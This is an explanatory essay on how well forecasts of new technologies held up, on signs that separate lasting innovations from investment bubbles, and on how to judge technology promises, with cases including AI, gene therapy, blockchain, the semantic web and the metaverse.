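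Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected equipment that removes carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. It captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Self-driving cars also progressed more slowly than predicted, at least judging by what executives promised.

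Solar power doesn't fit this pattern, because the agency's outlooks were much too slow even though people have to make, ship and install the panels. Forecasters also badly underestimated AI revenue, which measures use rather than capability. The AI Digest respondents slightly overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified.

Whether a technology was already on a steep, measured trend explains these cases better. Solar capacity, AI revenue and benchmark scores were all rising steeply, and forecasters mostly expected their growth to slow. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air had hardly begun, so forecasts for it relied mainly on plans for unbuilt plants. Solar panels also benefit from the repetition described earlier, which carbon capture plants lack. However, two climate technologies are little evidence for a general rule, and forecasters learn only afterwards which trends continue.

 

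Data center capacity in 2030 will provide a clearer test. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Data centers are large construction projects that need land, permits and power lines, but their capacity is also growing steeply. A total well below 92 gigawatts would favor the rule about physical deployment, while one far above it would favor the explanation based on trends.

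## How to tell a lasting innovation from a passing wave

Steep trends in solar power and AI revenue lasted longer than most forecasters expected, but nobody could be sure of that in advance. At the height of excitement about any technology, buyers and investors likewise struggle to tell whether it is a lasting innovation or a passing wave, meaning a technology that draws great attention and money but is little used afterward.

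Many people look first at the stock market and reason that if investors are paying absurd prices for shares in the companies behind a technology, the technology itself must be overrated.

### Which technologies produce bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2019 book on investment manias, Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 to find out why some new technologies produce bubbles and others don't. Most earlier research had looked only at bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare that approach to studying the diets of Triple Crown winners, who may have eaten a lot of oats, without checking whether the horses that came last did too.

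They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Investors don't know which businesses will profit from the technology.
- The public can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on it.
- A persuasive story leads many investors to the same belief. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, for example, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
- Many of the buyers are novices.

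A bubble can depend little on the technology involved. Charles Brush's electric arc lamps produced one in London but not in Cleveland, where he lit a square with twelve of them in 1879. Cleveland's business elite financed his company privately, while small investors in London could buy shares in his British affiliate on the stock exchange and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, before the market turned.

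Bubbles are also a poor guide to whether a technology will last. Goldfarb and Kirsch found booms and busts in radio shares, milder ones in television and the telephone, and no speculation in insulin, yet all four technologies lasted.

Their explanation of bubbles is partly circular. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with many novice investors and a recognizable story, which are also two of their four causes. They settled on their method before testing it on 30 more recent technologies, which is a better check than explaining the original 58, but the method predicted bubbles for some technologies that never had one.

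### Railways, radio and the internet

A bubble can easily form around a lasting innovation. Relative to the British economy, the Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times the size of the dot-com bubble. Railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, but Britain's rail network had roughly tripled in length since 1843. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Investors who bought at the peak had to wait until the 1960s to recover their money, but Americans kept listening to the radio throughout.

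The Nasdaq index lost 77% of its value after March 2000, and Amazon's shares fell by 95%. Yet online sales in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2005, according to figures in *The Conflation Problem* (Pellon, 2026). Online sales made up 0.9% of retail sales in 2000 and 15.4% in 2023. During the crash, sales were a far better guide than share prices to whether online shopping would last.

Booms don't always end in a crash, either. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn’t always come down* describes a study by William Goetzmann of 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After prices at least doubled within three years, they lost those gains only 10% of the time. Shares in a single new technology are riskier than a whole country's market, but the result is a reason not to treat every steep rise as a bubble.

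### The AI bubble in 2025 and 2026

In the November 2025 WIRED podcast episode *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, the journalist Brian Merchant described how AI fits Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions for a tech bubble. Nobody knew which AI businesses would profit. The chipmaker Nvidia had become a pure play on AI worth about 8% of the US stock market, and anyone with a trading app could buy its shares. Every investor could find something appealing in the story that AI would cure cancer and automate every job. AI scored 8 on a scale from 0 to 8.

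Goldfarb also told Merchant that AI is so uncertain that everyone is effectively a novice investor. If so, the condition about novice investors adds no information, because any highly uncertain technology would meet it. The score also doesn't measure how much damage a crash would do.

Small investors became more exposed to AI companies in 2026. *Updating Our AI Bubble Call*, a post on economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, points out that three of the most important AI companies had been private until then. SpaceX, which owns xAI, one of the three, sold shares to the public in mid-2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

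By late November AI shares had fallen sharply. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Krugman (2026) compared the drop to the first stage of the dot-com crash. He doubted that today's leading AI companies would keep the profits from AI, because Chinese companies offer most of the performance of the best models at a fraction of the cost. That is a good reason to doubt the share prices, but cheap competition would also help the technology spread. Earlier that month, Bernstein told Krugman (2026) in the interview *bubbel trubbel* that AI was probably a bubble and perhaps also transformational.

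An AI crash may leave less behind than the dot-com crash did. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains that the companies that laid fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and made the later internet cheap. Merchant noted that AI chips may not be much use after ten years. Buildings and power connections will last longer.

### Broad use and the spread of jobs

Other possible signs concern the technology itself. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for a general-purpose technology: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions in those industries more worthwhile. These inventions increase demand for the technology, which pays for more improvement.

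The criteria are easier to apply to an old technology than to a new one. The hearing aid was one of the first commercial products to use transistors, in the early 1950s, and a buyer then could easily have thought the transistor was a part for medical devices. Promoters of almost any technology can list industries that might use it, so actual use in several industries is much better evidence than such a list.

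Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, measured this on a large scale. They searched US patents for new phrases, kept those that appeared in highly cited patents, and used Wikipedia to pick out those that described technologies, which gave them 1,286 technologies. They then looked for the phrases in job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and in companies' calls with investors. The technologies mentioned most often in these calls also tended to appear in more industries, which supports the criterion of broad use.

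They also tested whether jobs involving important technologies spread to new regions faster than other technology jobs. For each technology, they calculated how unevenly its jobs were distributed across 917 urban areas, with zero meaning perfectly even. For technologies that came up in more than 100 calls, the average was 5.58 in the year the technology emerged, and it fell by 0.068 a year. At that rate, an even distribution would take

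5.58 / 0.068 = 82 years

Following each technology over time gives a shorter estimate of 54 years. But less important technologies spread at about the same pace, so how fast jobs reach new regions doesn't help distinguish them from more important ones.

Kalyani and colleagues found that the most and least discussed technologies differed significantly only in where they began. Five urban areas, including San Francisco, San Jose and New York, produced 46.5% of the patents that mentioned the most discussed technologies but only 24.6% of those that mentioned the least discussed, a ratio of 1.9. About 21% of all the technologies came up in more than 100 calls. If the same ratio applied to whole technologies rather than patents, learning that one came from these areas would raise its chance of being in that group from 21% to about 34%. Origin is therefore a weak sign, and Silicon Valley has also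 produced many technologies that faded.

A more serious problem is that the sample includes only technologies whose patents other inventors cited heavily, so it mostly omits waves that left nothing behind. The measure of importance also partly reflects attention. The self-driving car, for example, is among the most discussed technologies in the data, which end in 2019, when driverless taxis had barely begun.

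### Speed of improvement

A technology that improves quickly has more time to find uses before investors lose patience. In 2021 Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee estimated improvement rates for 1,757 fields of technology that cover nearly all US patents. They based the estimates on where each field's patents sit in the citation network, because earlier work on 30 fields had shown that this position tracks measured improvement. The estimates range from about 2% to more than 200% a year, and over 80% of the fields improve by less than 25% a year.

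Patents make it possible to estimate a rate before anyone has a long record of prices or performance. But a rate is useful only if we also know how much better the technology has to become. If it must improve by a factor *F* and gets better by a share *g* each year, the wait is

years = ln(*F*) / ln(1 + *g*)

A technology that must become 1,000 times better needs 31 years if it improves by 25% a year, but only ten if it doubles every year. A technology that is already good enough needs no further improvement. Fast improvement doesn't guarantee that anyone will want the product, or that a rival won't improve faster.

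### Customers who pay the full cost

Repeated purchases are more reliable evidence of lasting demand than enthusiasm is, but only if customers pay what the product costs to supply. The online toy shop eToys had $30 million in revenue in 1999, and investors valued it at $7.7 billion, more than 250 times its revenue. Its chief executive said it was "losing money fast on purpose" to build its brand. Toys "R" Us, which made a profit, took in $30 million in a single day. eToys closed when investors stopped covering its losses.

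A company with a profitable product can still lose money if it spends heavily on research. Suppose an AI company collects $2.4 billion a year from subscribers and spends $1 billion on running the service and $3 billion on training its next model. It loses $1.6 billion. If investors withdrew and it stopped training, it would make $1.4 billion a year from the model it already had, at least until competitors overtook it. If running the service cost $3 billion instead, every additional customer would add to the loss, as at eToys.

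Critics and optimists disagree about which case the AI industry resembles. In February 2026, American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* argued that AI companies, like Uber, had never offered anything that enough users would pay for to make a profit. The comparison with Uber is weak, because Uber reported an annual operating profit for 2023 after losing roughly $30 billion. The journalist Derek Thompson lost some of his confidence that AI was a bubble when revenue surged in 2026. Drawing on the economist Carlota Perez, he argued that general-purpose technologies usually attract too much building long before the revenue arrives, but that this time building and revenue were both growing at a historic rate. The payments firm Stripe also said AI companies were increasing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

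Revenue shows that people want the product, but not whether what they pay covers its full cost. Public companies have to publish accounts that separate the cost of providing a service from the cost of research, so outsiders can now check this for Anthropic.

### Inventions that do not exist yet

A promise is more credible if it doesn't depend on an invention nobody has made, such as the better error correction that quantum computers still need.

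A technology can survive until a missing invention arrives if it is useful while incomplete. *The Wrinkle In Forecasting Autonomous Cars*, an investor's essay from 2017, calls this "partial credit". Facebook and Amazon earned enough at each stage to pay for the next, whereas a car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs a driver. The essay correctly rejected Elon Musk's claim that Tesla owners would be able to sleep at the wheel within about two years. But it went too far in saying that autonomy earned no partial credit, because Waymo later earned some by limiting its taxis to mapped areas and giving them remote help.

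### Five technologies at the height of excitement

The table applies these signs to five technologies, using only what people could know at the time. No comparable count of online job advertisements exists for the first two.

| Technology and date | Broad use | Measured improvement | Job advertisements | Customers paying full cost | Independent of missing inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy, early 1999 | Many diseases, all within medicine | No clear benefit to patients | Unknown | None | No: it needed safer ways to deliver genes |
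| Semantic web, 2001 | Many industries, but only in plans | No agreed measure | Unknown | Almost none | No: it needed labeled web pages and capable software agents |
| Blockchain, end of 2017 | Currency trading; other uses mostly in trials | Weak: Bitcoin managed only a few transactions a second | Rising fast | Yes, mainly to trade currencies | Partly: currencies worked, but most business uses did not |
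| Metaverse, end of 2021 | Games; other uses mostly in plans | Headsets were better and cheaper | Rising fast | Yes for some games, no for Meta's project | No: it needed light, comfortable headsets |
| Large language models, end of 2023 | Writing, programming, customer service and more | Strong: 70% to 86% on a broad exam between two OpenAI models | Rising fast | Many paid, but probably not the full cost | Partly: useful if a person checked the output |

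Large language models showed the strongest signs of lasting, though a careful reader could still have doubted them. Doctorow's *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (December 2023) argued that AI makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised. In his example, a radiologist should study each scan for as long as before and then compare the result with the AI's, which should make radiology more accurate but also more expensive. Companies were instead selling AI as a way to employ fewer people. AI later saved radiologists work in the Swedish breast-screening trial, contrary to his example, and revenue from large language models grew faster than most forecasters expected.

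Tim Berners-Lee planned a semantic web, in which web pages would carry labels so that software agents could do things like arrange a medical appointment. People already had reasons to doubt the plan. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article warning that a company that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later its writer admitted that expectations had been too high. Doctorow argued in 2001 that people are too lazy and dishonest to label their pages accurately. The research boom faded after about 2010. The goal outlasted the labelling method, since AI agents now read ordinary pages to do much of what Berners-Lee described.

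Blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single organization controls. In December 2017 the price of Bitcoin, its best-known use, approached $20,000, and shares in an iced tea maker soared after it renamed itself Long Blockchain. That month the Australian stock exchange said it would move its settlement system to blockchain technology. It abandoned the project in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value within a year of its 2017 peak, then recovered and passed $100,000 in 2024. Blockchain has therefore lasted as a way to hold and trade digital currencies, but it has not so far become the new foundation for business that promoters described.

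The metaverse was meant to be a shared virtual world for work, shopping and leisure. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and planned to hire 10,000 people in Europe to build it. Online games that people were already paying for kept their players, but a year later Meta's main virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. By the end of 2025, the division responsible had lost more than $70 billion.

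### The collapse and recovery of gene therapy

Gene therapy became a lasting technology despite having some of the worst signs in the table. It treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, usually carried by a modified virus.

American doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. She did well, but she was also taking a drug for the condition, so nobody could tell how much the new gene had helped. By 1995 regulators had approved more than a hundred trials. That year a panel reviewing the field for the US National Institutes of Health found no clear proof that it had worked in any of them, and blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling the results.

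In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He controlled his liver disorder with diet and medicine, but volunteered to help test a treatment for babies with a deadlier form. He died four days after doctors injected him with the virus that carried the gene, which set off a massive immune reaction. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects, and that the trial's leader had a financial stake in a company that could benefit. The government suspended the university's gene therapy trials.

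The first convincing success came seven months later, in April 2000, when doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to infants born with almost none. Five of the 20 children treated in the Paris trial and a similar one in London later developed leukemia, and one of them died. The virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it next to a gene that can cause cancer. US regulators halted related trials, and investors left the field.

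Researchers could identify and work on the causes of both disasters. Some switched to a different virus that provokes a weaker immune reaction and rarely inserts itself into a patient's chromosomes. Others removed the parts of the older viruses that could switch on neighboring genes. This work took many years. European regulators approved a gene therapy for a rare fat-processing disorder in 2012, but it cost about €1 million, and its maker withdrew it after selling it to treat only one patient.

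In 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death, the United States approved Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness. Zolgensma, for a muscle-wasting disease that kills many infants, followed in 2019. In 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a liver disorder closely related to Gelsinger's, using a gene-editing therapy they designed for him alone.

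Gene therapy is still smaller than people promised. Treatments often cost more than $2 million, and in 2025 Pfizer dropped a hemophilia therapy less than a year after its US approval because few patients and doctors wanted it.

In 2003, the Paris doctors' results were a better guide to gene therapy's future than its lack of paying customers. The doctors had shown that it could correct a disease, and they knew why it had then caused harm. The semantic web never had a comparable success. But it is easy to pick out those results now that we know how gene therapy turned out, and many treatments with promising early results never recover from a setback.

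### How often the signs mislead

The table cannot prove that the signs work, because it has only five technologies and anyone who fills it in today knows what happened to them. A fair test would fix a long list of technologies in advance and have people score each one from documents of the time, without knowing its name. Nobody seems to have run that test on all five signs together.

Each sign has failed in known cases. Insulin has lasted for a century without being a general-purpose technology. German subsidies supported solar panels for years before the panels could compete on price, so a test of unsubsidized demand would have rejected them. Advertisements for blockchain jobs rose quickly even though most of the projects behind them achieved little. Job advertisements can also understate how widely a technology is used, because employers stop mentioning it once everyone uses it.

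Even a fairly good sign leads to many false alarms if most new technologies fade. Suppose one in five lasts, and a sign appears in 80% of those that last and 30% of those that don't. The chance that a technology with the sign will last is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 64%. Real signs aren't independent, because excitement produces job advertisements, patents and trial customers. Someone who counts these separately will become too confident.

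Sales are less exposed to this problem when customers keep paying after the excitement fades, as online shoppers did between 2000 and 2005. But this evidence comes after the peak, when the early investors have already made their decisions.

### Questions to ask about a new promise

A reader can still learn a lot from the promise itself. When Facebook became Meta in 2021, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within the next decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. Five questions show what that statement was worth:

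- **Which stage does it describe?** Zuckerberg was promising mass adoption, while most of what Meta could show was an early product or a video of something it had not built. The promise therefore depended on inventing better headsets, selling them and persuading people to keep using them.
- **What is the date?** "Within the next decade" means by late 2031, so the promise has not failed yet. A target for 2023 would have given investors an earlier warning.
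- **What would count as failure?** A billion users is a clear number, but "metaverse" is not a clear product. If online games count, Meta could claim success without anyone putting on a headset. A good resolution criterion would name the product and say how often people must use it.
- **Who gains if people believe it?** Meta needed developers and staff for the project, and wanted to depend less on phones made by Apple and Google's partners, so the announcement was weak evidence either way.
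- **How did the source's earlier forecasts turn out?** In 2017 Zuckerberg had set a goal of a billion people in virtual reality, without a date. Four years later the company was still far from it, and he set a similar goal again.

A forecaster's record is most useful for judging forecasts of the same kind. Krugman was badly wrong in 1998 about the internet's effect on the economy, but in 2005 he correctly warned of a housing bubble. So his views on AI share prices deserve more attention than that famous mistake suggests, but his record gives less reason to trust him on AI's effect on productivity.

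If a source gives probabilities, readers can score them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a source that scores higher than that over many forecasts would have done better by always saying 50%.
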